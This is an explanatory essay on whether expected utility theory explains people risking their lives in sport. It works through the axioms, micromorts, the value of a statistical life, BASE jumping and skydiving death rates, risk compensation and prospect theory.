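# Do people maximise utility when they risk their lives in sport?

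## What the theory claims and what would count against it

A person who insures the house against fire and wears a seat belt for a short drive may also climb cliffs without a rope, parachute from bridges or ski on slopes that can avalanche, accepting a real chance of death for no material gain. Such a person seems to hold opposite attitudes to the same loss. This seems to conflict with expected utility theory, the standard account in economics and philosophy of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. Whether it does depends on what the theory claims, and people who use it have meant several different things by it.

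### The formula

The theory divides a decision into acts, states and outcomes. An act is something the person can do. A state is a fact that the person cannot control, such as the weather or the soundness of a hold, and an outcome is what an act and a state produce together. Each outcome has a probability, given the act, and a utility, a number for how strongly the person prefers it. The expected utility of an act is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability:

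$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the person performs act $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome. The best act is the one with the highest total.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry with an umbrella to carry has a utility of 5, getting wet 0, and walking dry with free hands 10. Carrying the umbrella gives 5 for certain, while leaving it gives an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities were 4, 2 and 8 instead, the order of the outcomes would be the same, but carrying the umbrella would give 4 and leaving it 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The sizes of the gaps between outcomes therefore matter as well as their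 order. Two people can both rank a climb they survive above a day at home, and a day at home above death, and still differ over whether to climb.

Utility is different from money. Daniel Bernoulli pointed out in 1738 that a rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of winning 20,000, while a poor man would be foolish to do so, because each extra ducat is worth less to someone who already has many. The same reasoning explains why a homeowner can sensibly pay more for insurance than the average loss, since losing the house would hurt so much more than paying the premium.

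Most decision theorists now use "utility" to describe what a person prefers, whether or not it is in that person's own interest. A father who would rather die than let his child die has a utility function like anyone else.

### What the axioms guarantee

An old argument for maximising expected utility appeals to the long run. If a person takes the same gamble many times, the average utility per round will very probably be close to the expected utility. One objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that people make many important decisions only once or a few times. The objection is stronger when the gamble can be fatal, because death ends the series. Someone who plans a thousand jumps, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving them all.

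The better answer comes from a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It starts from four axioms about preferences between lotteries, meaning any options whose possible outcomes have known probabilities.

- *Completeness.* Of any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity.* Someone who prefers the ridge to the gully, and the gully to staying at home, also prefers the ridge to staying at home.
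- *Continuity.* If one outcome is best, another is worst and a third lies between, some mixture of chances of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one for certain. A person who would refuse even a one-in-a-billion chance of death, whatever the gain, breaks this axiom.
- *Independence.* Adding the same chance of the same third outcome to two options does not change which is preferable. Someone who prefers the ridge to the gully also prefers "the ridge if it is dry, home if it is wet" to "the gully if it is dry, home if it is wet". Choices between gambles, climbers' choices included, are the place to look for breaches.

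Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences obey all four axioms, there is a utility function such that the person always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. They constructed this function by giving the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability of the best outcome in a gamble between the best and the worst that the person would be equally happy with.

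Suppose a climber would most like to climb and survive, would next prefer a day at home, and would least like to die. Suppose also that she is indifferent between staying at home and a climb with a 0.001 chance of killing her. If death has a utility of 0 and a climb she survives has a utility of 1, staying at home has a utility of 0.999. She would climb at any lower risk and stay at home at any higher one.

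The axioms don't restrict what a person may want. They require her preferences to be consistent, and an observer can represent any consistent preferences as utility maximisation, whether they are for summits, quiet evenings or physical danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes this as a minimal account of rationality, one that leaves aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable.

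### Why accepting danger does not refute it

For a single dangerous act the formula reduces to a short inequality. Let $p$ be the chance that a jump kills the jumper, $L$ the utility lost by dying (the value to the jumper of the rest of life), and $B$ the benefit of the jump over the next best thing to do. The person jumps if

$$B > pL$$

With $L = 100$ and $p = 0.001$, the right-hand side is 0.1. The jump has to be worth a thousandth of everything the jumper still has to live for. If that is forty more years, all equally good, a thousandth of it is about fifteen days. One might find that a high price or a low one, but there is nothing incoherent in paying it. (The inequality counts the benefit even when the jump is fatal. If only survivors enjoy it, the threshold rises from 0.1 to about 0.1001, which is the indifferent climber's case on a different scale.)

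The seat belt fits the same inequality with the same $L$. Suppose that wearing it on one drive reduces the chance of death by half a millionth. That reduction is worth 0.00005 on this scale, but for most people the trouble of fastening the belt is smaller still, and they give up no enjoyment by wearing it. Unroped climbing carries a far larger $p$ and, for the people who do it, a far larger $B$. Climbers could often climb the same cliff with a rope, however, and $B$ is then only the benefit that going without the rope adds. The taste required to justify the risk is then more specific, but no less consistent.

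So the fact that somebody jumped is very weak evidence. If the theory is right, the jump shows that $B$ was above 0.1 for that person, and a refusal would have shown that it was below. Even this assumes that the observer knows how dangerous the jumper thought the jump was. Many theorists take the probabilities in the formula to be the person's own degrees of belief, and a jumper who puts the danger at one in ten thousand needs a benefit of only 0.01. An observer therefore cannot tell from one jump whether the person loves jumping or thinks the danger is small.

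A single choice cannot count against the theory, but a pattern of choices can. Suppose someone accepts a jump at a 0.002 chance of death and, with nothing else changed, turns down the same jump at 0.001. Accepting implies that $B$ is above 0.2 and refusing implies that it is below 0.1, so no value of $B$ fits both choices.

The main difficulty in testing the theory on people who seek danger is that the jumper can reply that the two jumps were never the same, because surviving a more dangerous one is a different and finer thing. Decision theorists permit this kind of redescription. In the statistician Leonard Savage's version of the theory, "I have a tennis racquet" is not a proper outcome, since a racquet is worth more at the tennis court than at the beach; the outcome has to be "I bring a tennis racquet to the beach". By the same reasoning, "I survive a jump that kills one person in five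 hundred" could be an outcome of its own. But if theorists can redescribe the outcomes after any choice that seems to contradict the theory, no choice can count against it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern saw part of this problem and conceded that a specific utility of gambling, a liking for the risk itself, could not be formulated at the level of their axioms without contradiction. In a fair test, therefore, researchers decide how to describe the outcomes before anyone chooses, and they count the danger as part of an outcome only if evidence other than the choice being tested supports doing so.

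### Units for danger, and a price

Chances of death in sport are mostly small, and small decimals are hard to compare. Ronald Howard, a decision analyst at Stanford University, proposed measuring them in micromorts. One micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death. In *Microrisks for Medical Decision Analysis*, Howard (1989) put the risk from motor vehicles at the time at about 270 micromorts a year. A general anaesthetic carries about 10, excluding the risk of the operation, according to an article in the mathematics magazine Plus. Scientific American's *The Creepy Calculus of Measuring Death Risk* gives seven for running a marathon. The jump with $p = 0.001$ is 1,000 micromorts, or nearly four years of motor vehicle risk at Howard's rate.

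Economists also put a money value on such chances, using the value of a statistical life. This is the money people trade for a small change in their risk of death, divided by that change. If 10,000 people would each pay 1,420 US dollars to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay 14.2 million dollars to avert one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives this value for 2025, which is equivalent to 14.20 dollars per micromort.

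The figure depends heavily on income. Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026), in *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*, estimated a world average of 3.76 million international dollars (dollars adjusted for what they buy in each country) for 2024. They also warn that people often misread the term as the value of saving a particular person's life. The figure is a rate of exchange for small risks, so someone who would accept one micromort for 14.20 dollars would not necessarily accept a million of them at the same rate. *Euthanizing the value of a statistical life* argues for dropping the name and speaking instead of a willingness to swap other goods for a "microrisk reduction".

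Some of these prices come from surveys that ask people what they would pay. Others come from revealed preference, which means inferring what people want from what they choose. This only makes sense where people had a choice, so it matters whether a risk is voluntary. A voluntary risk is one that a person chooses and could decline, rather than one imposed by others. *Why take the risk?*, an article on drivers who enter floodwater, counts extreme sports as voluntary risks and natural hazards as mostly involuntary. It also counts a danger as voluntary if the person did not seek it out but could walk away.

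*Toward a Responsibility-Catering Prioritarian Ethical Theory of Risk* sets out the philosopher Carl Cranor's list of conditions for acceptable risk. People seem to tolerate more danger when they take it on themselves, and Cranor concludes that the dangers of mountain climbing or scuba diving should not be used to justify other risks. A climber who accepts 1,000 micromorts on a mountain has not agreed to accept them from a chemical plant.

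### Three claims under one name

"People maximise utility" can mean that people choose consistently, that they calculate, or that they choose what feels best. Each could be true while the other two are false, and evidence against one is often irrelevant to the others.

The theorem concerns only consistency, which is compatible with almost any mental process. Several philosophers, including Jean Hampton and Lyle Zynda, have argued that a person can be representable by a utility function without having one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who can be represented as maximising expected utility can equally be represented as failing to maximise it, with degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. Economists who use the theory only to predict choices can accept this, because they make no claim about the mechanism behind those choices. But anyone who says that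 climbers weigh up the odds is making a claim about how climbers decide.

Utility is easily confused with feeling because the word has had two meanings. Jeremy Bentham, the eighteenth-century philosopher, used it for pleasure and pain, and economists later used it to describe choices. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) calls these experienced utility and decision utility. Experienced utility is how good or bad an episode feels while it lasts, summed over its duration. Decision utility is the weight an outcome carries in a choice, inferred from what the person chooses. The paper adds remembered utility, which is how good or bad a person later judges an episode to have been.

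Their example is a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock every time he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he has no preference between them. The two toasters have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utilities.

Economists had two standard reasons for ignoring experienced utility. They held that nobody can measure it, and that choices already reveal it because rational people who want pleasant experiences will choose them. Kahneman and colleagues reject both reasons. On the second, they argue that economists should test whether people choose what feels best instead of assuming it. They do not claim that pleasure is all that matters, and they limit their analysis to cases where someone has separately judged that it is what counts.

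Only choices that no single utility function fits are evidence against consistency, such as circular preferences or the jumper who takes the 0.002 jump but refuses the 0.001 one. A change of mind between planning and acting is harder to judge. The economist Robin Hanson calls concrete, detailed thinking about what is close "near mode" and abstract thinking about what is distant "far mode". He associates bold acts with far mode and safe, feasible ones with near mode. A climber at home in March may want to climb a route without a rope, then not want to when she is at the foot of the wall in July. If she has noticed loose rock in the meantime, her probabilities have changed, but her preferences may not have. If she has learned nothing new, she has ranked the same options in two ways, which counts against consistency.

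Whether people calculate depends on how they decide, so the evidence is what they look up, notice and think about before they commit themselves. A skier who follows the tracks of the party ahead without assessing the avalanche danger has not calculated. Her choices may still satisfy every axiom if the tracks tend to lead where she would have gone had she calculated.

Testing whether people choose what feels best requires measuring the feeling separately from the choice, by asking people during the episode or by reading bodily signs. A mountaineer would count against the claim if he is cold and frightened for most of an expedition, would have felt better at home, knew this in advance, and goes again. The advance knowledge matters because if he expected to enjoy himself, he was trying to choose what feels best and forecast badly. If he goes back because the last trip has improved in memory,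 he may be following remembered utility. Neither forecasting badly nor following remembered utility breaks an axiom.

When somebody breaks an axiom, it is unclear whether the person or the axiom is at fault. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man wired to a machine with settings from 0 to 1,000, each giving a shock imperceptibly stronger than the last. He receives 10,000 dollars for every step up and can never turn the dial down. Each step looks worth taking, but at the top he is in such agony that he would give all the money back to be at 0. His preferences are circular, yet none of them seems foolish on its own. A group of skiers who keep agreeing to ski a slope very slightly steeper than the last are in much the same position.

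Completeness is also open to doubt, since a person may have no settled view on how a summit compares with ten more years of family life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rival theories, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists four main challenges to expected utility: goods that cannot be compared, infinite or unbounded value, probabilities too vague to express as a single number, and aversion to risk. All four come up in mountaineering, where climbers risk their own lives and nobody can put an exact figure on the chance that a given slope will slide.

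## BASE jumping and skydiving: the price of an accepted risk

BASE jumpers parachute from buildings, antennas, spans (bridges, arches and domes) and earth (usually cliffs). They start much lower than skydivers, who jump from aircraft, and they carry no reserve parachute. The inequality $B > pL$ is well suited to both sports because each jump is a separate act and researchers have tried to count how many jumps end in death. In *Comparison of the Personality Traits of Male and Female BASE Jumpers*, Monasterio, Mei-Dan and colleagues (2018) quote the two usual figures for BASE jumping, a 0.04 per cent chance of death per jump and a 1.7 per cent chance per participant per year, though neither is based on much evidence.

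### How dangerous the jumps are

The figure of 0.04 per cent comes from a study by Soreide and colleagues of 20,850 jumps from a single Norwegian cliff, the Kjerag massif. Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, gives nine deaths there between 1995 and 2005, or one in every 2,317 jumps. With so few deaths, chance alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.08 per cent. Laver, Pengas and Mei-Dan (2017), in *Injuries in extreme sports*, point out that the study has no data on the jumpers' experience. They also suggest that a 1,000-metre cliff is a relatively safe place to jump, so the rate may understate the risk of jumping from bridges and buildings.

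*BASE Jumping in the Lauterbrunnen Valley* (Brodmann Maeder, Andenmatten and colleagues, 2023) gives the newest per-jump estimate of the risk of death. It reports 39 deaths in the Swiss valley between 2007 and 2016. Nobody had counted the jumps, but the presidents of the Swiss Base Association guessed that there were about 5,000 in 2006 and 20,000 in 2016. Ten years at those rates would give 50,000 to 200,000 jumps, so the paper puts the risk at 0.02 to 0.08 per cent per jump. If the number of jumps rose steadily between the two guesses, the risk was about 0.03 per cent.

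The annual figure is older. *Parachuting from fixed objects* (Westman, Rosén and colleagues, 2008) estimated one death per 60 participants in 2002. According to the blog of Dark Peak Fell Runners, a running club, this means 12 deaths among an estimated 700 people. The estimate uses a single year's deaths and a guess at the number of jumpers in a sport that is partly illegal. Westman told Live Science, in *The Truth About Skydiving Risks*, that it is very difficult to give a valid figure.

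The two estimates are at least consistent. At 0.04 per cent a jump, about 43 jumps a year would carry a 1.7 per cent risk. Healio's *Most BASE jumping injuries found to be severe* (2014) reports that jumpers surveyed by the surgeon Omer Mei-Dan had made a median of 286 jumps over a median of six years, which is roughly 48 a year.

Later figures suggest a lower annual risk. Bouchat and Brymer counted 223 deaths in *BASE Jumping Fatalities Between 2007 and 2017* (2019), or about 20 a year. In *What Is So Special about Wingsuit BASE Jumpers?* (2022), Bouchat, Feletti and colleagues used equipment manufacturers' data to put the number of participants in 2017 at around 3,000. The annual risk of death would then be 0.7 per cent, or 1 per cent if there were only 2,000 jumpers, the figure Mei-Dan used in 2014. The risk could be much higher in individual years. Mei-Dan said in 2014 that about 22 of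 those 2,000 had died in the past few months.

Skydiving has better data. USPA's *How Safe is Skydiving?*, from the United States Parachute Association, records 16 civilian deaths in 2025 and an estimated 3.47 million jumps. Deaths vary a lot from year to year (20 in 2022 and 9 in 2024), so pooled figures are more reliable. From 2016 to 2025 there were 149 deaths in about 34 million jumps, or 4.3 micromorts a jump. The number of jumps is the least certain figure, because USPA estimates it from a survey of its members. FAI's *T&S Safety Report 2024*, from the world air sports federation, gives 27 deaths in 41 countries, and FAI puts the number of solo jumps in those countries at just under 6 million, so the rate is similar. Skydiving was more dangerous in the past. The review *Recreational Skydiving* gives 17 micromorts a jump for Sweden from 1964 to 2003, and 8 for the last decade of that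 period.

BASE jumping is roughly 90 times as deadly per jump as skydiving. Laver and colleagues cite a much smaller figure, five to eight times, but it covers injuries as well as deaths, and injuries are far more common.

### What a jump has to be worth

The US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life for 2025 equals 14.20 dollars per micromort. A BASE jump with a 0.04 per cent risk of death carries 400 micromorts, so it must be worth about 5,680 dollars to a jumper who trades money for risk at that rate. The last column of the table gives the same risk as expected loss of life, for someone with forty equally good years ahead.

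| Activity | Micromorts | Price of the risk | Expected life lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One skydive, US, 2016–2025 | 4.3 | $60 | 1.5 hours |
| One BASE jump, Lauterbrunnen, lowest estimate | 195 | $2,800 | 3 days |
| One BASE jump, Kjerag | 400 | $5,700 | 6 days |
| One BASE jump, Lauterbrunnen, highest estimate | 780 | $11,100 | 11 days |
| One year of BASE jumping, at 1.7 per cent | 17,000 | $241,000 | 8 months |

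The price of a single jump is high but not absurd. Plenty of people spend 5,700 dollars on a holiday, and nobody calls them irrational for it. The price of a year of jumping is harder to explain, because few people could pay 241,000 dollars a year for a hobby. Giving up eight months of expected life for every twelve months of jumping implies a very strong taste for it.

However, 14.20 dollars is an average across a population in which most people do not BASE jump. A jumper who would pay at most 1,000 dollars for a jump, and takes it at a risk of 400 micromorts, is accepting risk at 2.50 dollars per micromort. That may mean she values her remaining life less than other people do, or has less money to spend on safety. An observer can't tell from the jump alone whether she loves jumping or accepts risk for little money, but might be able to tell from her other choices. If she would demand at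 least 5,680 dollars, the average rate, to accept the same 400 micromorts at work, the jump must be worth at least that much to her.

Repetition matters too. If every jump carries the same risk $p$, the chance of dying at some point in $n$ jumps is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each jump carries a 0.04 per cent risk of death, the chance of dying within 132 jumps, the average in Monasterio and colleagues' sample of 83 jumpers, is 5 per cent. It is 10 per cent for 250 jumps, about the number a typical jumper had made after six years, according to *Self-Transcendence in Mountaineering and BASE Jumping* (Monasterio and Cloninger, 2019). For 2,300 jumps, the most anyone in the sample of 83 had made, it is 60 per cent. This is probably too high for the man who made them, since someone who has survived 2,300 jumps is likely to have been safer than average on each one.

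A maximiser ignores the risks already survived and considers only whether the next jump is worth 400 micromorts. But her choices about single jumps must also be consistent with her view of the whole series. If someone accepts each of 250 jumps as it comes, but would have refused at the start to accept a one-in-ten chance of death in exchange for all 250, she is like Quinn's man with the dial. No single value of $B$ fits both attitudes, unless she learned something along the way, such as that jumping was better than she had expected.

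People who love the sport also lose more by dying, because $L$ includes all the jumps still to come. With 250 equally good jumps ahead, the benefit needed to justify each one rises by roughly a tenth. The keenest jumpers therefore have slightly more reason for caution than the simple calculation suggests.

### Can any jump count against the theory?

None of these numbers has tested the theory that jumpers maximise utility. At 195 micromorts the jump had to be worth at least 2,800 dollars, and at 780 it had to be worth at least 11,100. If a new study put the risk at 4,000 micromorts, we would conclude that jumpers value a jump at 56,800 dollars or more. If we can assume a large enough benefit, we can explain any jump at any death rate, so saying that someone jumped because it was worth it to her tells us only that she jumped.

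Personality questionnaires offer a little independent evidence that jumpers have an unusual taste for risk. Monasterio and Cloninger report that BASE jumpers average 7.9 on a scale of harm avoidance, compared with 12.4 for the general population. But a low score on one part of that scale means "risk-taking", so the result partly restates the behaviour we want to explain.

Economists reply to the charge that they can use the theory without knowing how large $B$ is, to predict what should happen when something else changes and $B$ stays the same. If jumping becomes more dangerous or more expensive, the people who only just thought it worthwhile should stop, and if it becomes safer or cheaper, more people should start. If jumpers respond in the opposite direction, a large $B$ can't by itself explain that, even though it can explain why they jump.

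There is some evidence that BASE jumpers respond to bans. Many places ban the sport, but Lauterbrunnen never has, and jumpers come there from all over the world. The number of jumps there seems to have quadrupled in ten years. This evidence is fairly weak, because the valley's beauty and very high cliffs may also attract them. It is harder to tell from death counts whether jumpers respond to danger. National Geographic (2019) asked whether BASE jumping in wingsuits (fabric suits that let the wearer glide) was getting safer or people were just doing it less. Either would reduce the number of deaths, and only a count of the jumps could help us tell which had happened. Skydiving provides a better test, because it had a change in danger whose date and purpose are clear.

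### What activation devices should change

An automatic activation device is a small computer packed with the parachute. It tracks altitude and speed of descent and opens the reserve parachute if the jumper is still falling fast close to the ground. The best-known model, the Cypres, appeared in the early 1990s. USPA says that all student equipment now includes such a device and that at least 90 per cent of experienced skydivers carry one.

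Safety equipment can change behaviour. Suppose a jumper chooses how hard to push, $x$. Her enjoyment is $10x - x^2$, so each extra bit of daring adds less than the one before, and each unit of daring costs her 4 in expected loss of life. She then maximises

$$10x - x^2 - 4x$$

Her best choice is $x = 3$, where the danger lowers her utility by 12. Now suppose new equipment halves the danger of each unit. If she stayed at $x = 3$, the danger would lower her utility by 6, but her best choice is now $x = 4$, where it lowers her utility by 8. She gives up part of the extra safety by being more daring, which economists and psychologists call risk compensation. The compensation is partial here because the loss from danger still falls from 12 to 8.

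Compensation is usually expected to be partial, but maximisation does not guarantee this. If each unit of daring had initially carried a danger cost of 8, the jumper would have started at $x = 1$ with a total danger cost of 8. Halving the danger per unit would move her to $x = 3$ and a total cost of 12. She would be in more danger than before the improvement, but better off by her own judgement.

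The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim, which he called risk homeostasis. In his theory, people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour to maintain it, as a thermostat adjusts the heating. If equipment makes an activity safer, they take more chances until the risk is back at the old level, so only a change in the target has a lasting effect on risk.

The activation device is a useful test because it protects only people who fail to open a parachute in time, not those who hit the ground too fast under an open one. A maximiser weighs the thrill of a fast landing against its danger. The device changes neither, so she should land much as she did before. If she compensates at all, she should do so where the device helps, by taking less care to open her parachute on time. Someone with a target level of risk will accept more danger from any other source, including landings,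 to get back to that level.

### What happened to the deaths

Few skydivers in the United States now die because they didn't open a parachute in time. Such deaths fell from 40 per cent of the total in 1983 to 1987 to 4 per cent in 2017, according to *Malfunction, Malfunction, Malfunction*, Parachutist's summary of the 2017 deaths. The magazine partly credits better training and more dependable parachutes, and *A Positive Direction*, USPA's summary for 2021, adds that skydivers now open their parachutes higher.

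Some jumpers seem to rely on the device. Skydive Mag's *The Safety Paradox* (2016) reports a "horrifying number" of people saved by a Cypres after they were unsure about opening their own reserve and waited for the device to do it. A utility maximiser might become careless in this way. But the article gives no count, and people who are confused in free fall may not be relying on the device deliberately.

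The argument for homeostasis comes from *Risk Homeostasis* (2020), a draft paper on the introduction of the Cypres. It reports that fewer skydivers died from opening their parachutes too late or not at all, more died under an open parachute, and the yearly total stayed about the same. The paper proposes Wilde's theory as a possible explanation.

A simpler explanation for the pattern is that parachutes changed at about the same time. Laver and colleagues note that modern equipment has reduced deaths and injuries overall while making landings faster. The safety adviser at Skydive Arizona, a large jumping centre, wrote in Skydive Mag's *Dangerous Trends* (2013) that landing was hardly a concern in the late 1980s but became a major cause of death in the 1990s. Some skydivers turn low on purpose to build up speed before they land, which is exciting but can be fatal. A parachute that makes such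 landings more fun raises $B$ for a fast landing, and maximisers will make more of them whether or not they carry an activation device. To blame the device, we would need to show that the people who bought it started landing more dangerously than those who did not.

A steady death toll is also a poor measure of risk. If more people are jumping and the same number die, each jump has become safer. USPA says that skydiving grew considerably while deaths slowly declined from their peak in the late 1970s.

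Later figures fit risk homeostasis less well. Hart and Griffith (2003), in *Human Error*, counted 308 US skydiving deaths between 1993 and 2001, about 34 a year. By USPA's figures, deaths averaged 23 a year from 2004 to 2008 and 13 a year from 2021 to 2025. The risk per jump fell from 9.1 to 3.5 micromorts between those two periods.

Landing problems caused a larger share of deaths in 2023 than usual because other deaths had fallen. Parachutist's *A Widespread Improvement* attributes six of the ten deaths that year to landing problems, compared with 35 per cent of the 391 deaths over the twenty years from 2004. That 35 per cent is about seven deaths a year, so the number of landing deaths in 2023 was slightly below average.

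Even if Wilde's target applies to a person's risk over time, as a defender could argue, the long-run figures rule out a full return to the earlier risk. Skydivers may have made more jumps as each became safer, but yearly deaths per member still fell. In 1961 the US association had 3,353 members, and Scott (2019), in *Skydiving Fatalities Hit Historic Low*, gives 14 deaths for that year, or one for every 240 members. *Risk Assessment, Decision Making and Their Impact on Safety in Sports Parachuting* puts the membership at 39,827 by the end of 2018, when there were 13 deaths that year, or one for about every 3,000 members. Some of those who died may not have been members, but that could hardly account for a twelvefold difference.

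Skydive Arizona provides a test from the opposite direction. Around 2007 it strictly limited intentional turns near the ground. If skydivers sought a fixed level of risk, as homeostasis predicts, they should have taken other risks instead and continued to die. The centre's adviser reports more than 600,000 jumps over the next six years without a death among civilian skydivers, compared with the four or five expected at the national rate. This result does not fit homeostasis, although he was assessing his own centre's policy and the most daring jumpers may have gone elsewhere.

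The evidence counts against a return to the old level of risk. Wilde's defender can still reply that the target level has fallen since 1961, and perhaps it has, but without a separate measure of the target this is no different from assuming a larger $B$. The evidence gives much weaker support to maximisation, because the theory allows almost any amount of compensation and the clearest sign of compensation is an anecdote about people who waited too long.

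### Do jumpers know the odds?

All the prices above assume that jumpers know how dangerous a jump is. A BASE jumper who believes the risk is 40 micromorts rather than 400 needs a benefit of only 568 dollars, so she may have quite ordinary tastes and a mistaken belief. (A jumper might also know the right figure and give it too little weight when choosing, which is a different mistake.)

Ignorance of the danger seems unlikely to explain why jumpers take the risk, since 72 per cent of those in Mei-Dan's survey had witnessed a death or serious injury in the sport.

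A jumper who has seen someone else die may still underestimate her own risk. Monasterio and colleagues cite research in which extreme athletes tended to underestimate risks and to be optimistic about their own chance of injury. Such athletes also tend to blame accidents on the victim rather than the circumstances. A jumper who watches a friend hit a cliff can decide that the friend made a mistake which she would not have made. She will often be right that the friend made a mistake, since Hart and Griffith found that human error was the main cause of 86 per cent of skydiving deaths. But she may be wrong to think that skilled people don't make such mistakes. In the Lauterbrunnen accident records, 91 of the 106 people whose experience was known had made more than 50 BASE jumps.

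Confidence also grows with practice. In a study described in Parachutist's *Safety Check* (2025), the sports psychologist Dominic McNeil and colleagues found that skydivers with more jumps felt surer of their abilities and less anxious about the risks. Some of that confidence is justified, because jumpers become more skilled. But a safe record is poor evidence that the danger is small. Someone making 250 BASE jumps has a 90 per cent chance of surviving them all if the risk is 400 micromorts per jump, and a 99 per cent chance if it is 40. A jumper who survives them has therefore learned almost nothing about which figure is right. Parachutist's *Risk Assessment, Decision Making and Skydiving Safety* concludes that growing confidence had very probably led jumpers who exceeded their abilities to underestimate the risks or overrate their skill.

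Mei-Dan surveyed people at BASE jumping meetings, so anyone who saw an accident and gave up the sport was unlikely to be there. The figure of 72 per cent therefore does not show that witnessing a death leaves people's behaviour unchanged. To find out whether people jump because they value it highly or because they underestimate the danger, researchers could ask jumpers to estimate their own risk, show them the best available figures for people with similar experience, and see who jumps less afterwards. If jumpers accept a higher figure than their own and carry on as before, that would be good evidence that a jump is worth thousands of dollars to them.

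## Climbers, racers and divers choosing between gambles

The number of jumps someone makes doesn't show whether they love jumping or misjudge the danger. In an experiment, researchers can tell people the odds and see what they choose. Economists and psychologists have run such experiments since the 1950s, mostly with money and often with students, and expected utility has described people's choices poorly. One study's subjects included car racers, rock climbers and divers.

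### The Allais choices and Rabin's argument

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published two choices that many people make in a way that fits no utility function. In the version most textbooks now use, a person draws one of 100 numbered tickets and wins a prize in millions of dollars. The person chooses first between lotteries A and B, then between C and D.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
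|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Many people prefer A to B, because A makes them rich for certain. They also prefer D to C, because 10 and 11 per cent feel like much the same chance and five million is a lot more than one. If they maximise expected utility, the first preference implies

$$0.11\,U(1) > 0.01\,U(0) + 0.10\,U(5)$$

once we subtract the 0.89 chance of a million that A and B share. The second implies

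$$0.11\,U(1) < 0.01\,U(0) + 0.10\,U(5)$$

once we subtract the 0.89 chance of nothing that C and D share. No utilities satisfy both.

People break the independence axiom here. Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever lottery the person picks, so they give no reason to prefer either one. If you cover the last column of the table, the two choices are identical. Leonard Savage made the usual choices when Allais put the lotteries to him. He then set the lotteries out in a table like this one and decided that he had been wrong to prefer D. His change of mind is some support for independence as a standard of good reasoning, but his first answer is also evidence about what people do.

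Another difficulty concerns small stakes. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin showed that Bernoulli's point about the declining value of extra money cannot explain caution about small bets. The forum post *Risk aversion does not explain people’s betting behaviours* works through an example. Neville would refuse an even chance of gaining 55 dollars or losing 50, and would do so at any level of wealth below 20,000 dollars. For him, then, the next 55 dollars are worth no more than the last 50. It follows that a dollar at the top of that range is worth at most 10/11 of a dollar at the bottom, 105 dollars lower. Between 15,000 and 19,935 dollars there are 47 such steps, so the value of a dollar falls to at most

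$$\left(\tfrac{10}{11}\right)^{47} \approx 0.011$$

of what it was. With 15,000 dollars, Neville would therefore have to refuse an even chance of losing 1,500 dollars or gaining 150,000. Plenty of people would refuse the small bet, but very few of them would refuse the large one.

Some people who replied to the post defend Neville by saying that he may suspect the coin is crooked or think the bet is not worth the trouble. Both are sensible reasons to refuse a stranger's offer, but neither involves the declining value of money, so these defenders concede Rabin's point.

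The same arithmetic applies to days of life. Suppose a climber who expects to live another 15,000 days, or 41 years, would refuse an even chance of gaining 55 days or losing 50, and would still refuse it with any remaining life expectancy up to 55 years. If extra days never become more valuable as they add up, she must also refuse an even chance of gaining 410 years or losing four. So the declining value of extra time poorly explains why people are careful about small amounts of it.

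### How much a small chance weighs

The best-known alternative is prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992 as cumulative prospect theory. In this theory people judge outcomes as gains or losses from where they stand now, and losses count for more than gains of the same size. They also treat a stated probability as if it were larger or smaller than it is, which is called probability weighting. The 1992 version replaces a probability $p$ with a weight

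$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

If $\gamma$ is 1, the weight equals the probability, as in expected utility. Tversky and Kahneman estimated $\gamma$ at 0.69 for losses. A 0.1 per cent chance of a loss then has the weight

$$w(0.001) = \frac{0.00851}{1.0114} \approx 0.0084$$

or about 0.84 per cent, more than eight times the stated chance. At the other end of the scale, a 90 per cent chance weighs only about 77 per cent. *Rediscovering risk* notes that researchers have often put the crossover between overweighting and underweighting at a probability of 0.3 to 0.4.

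The function explains the Allais choices. With Tversky and Kahneman's exponent for gains, 0.61, raising a chance of winning from 99 to 100 per cent adds 8.8 percentage points of weight, while raising it from 10 to 11 per cent adds 0.9. The ticket that pays nothing in lottery B therefore lowers B's value much more than the same ticket lowers D's.

In his review of how people treat rare events, Barberis, an economist at Yale, distinguishes overestimating their probability from overweighting them in decisions. Lichtenstein and colleagues found in 1978 that people overestimate how often rare causes of death occur. The dominant view on overweighting is that even people who are aware of a rare outcome give it more weight in a decision than expected utility would. A climber could know that the chance is 0.1 per cent and still decide as though it were 0.84 per cent.

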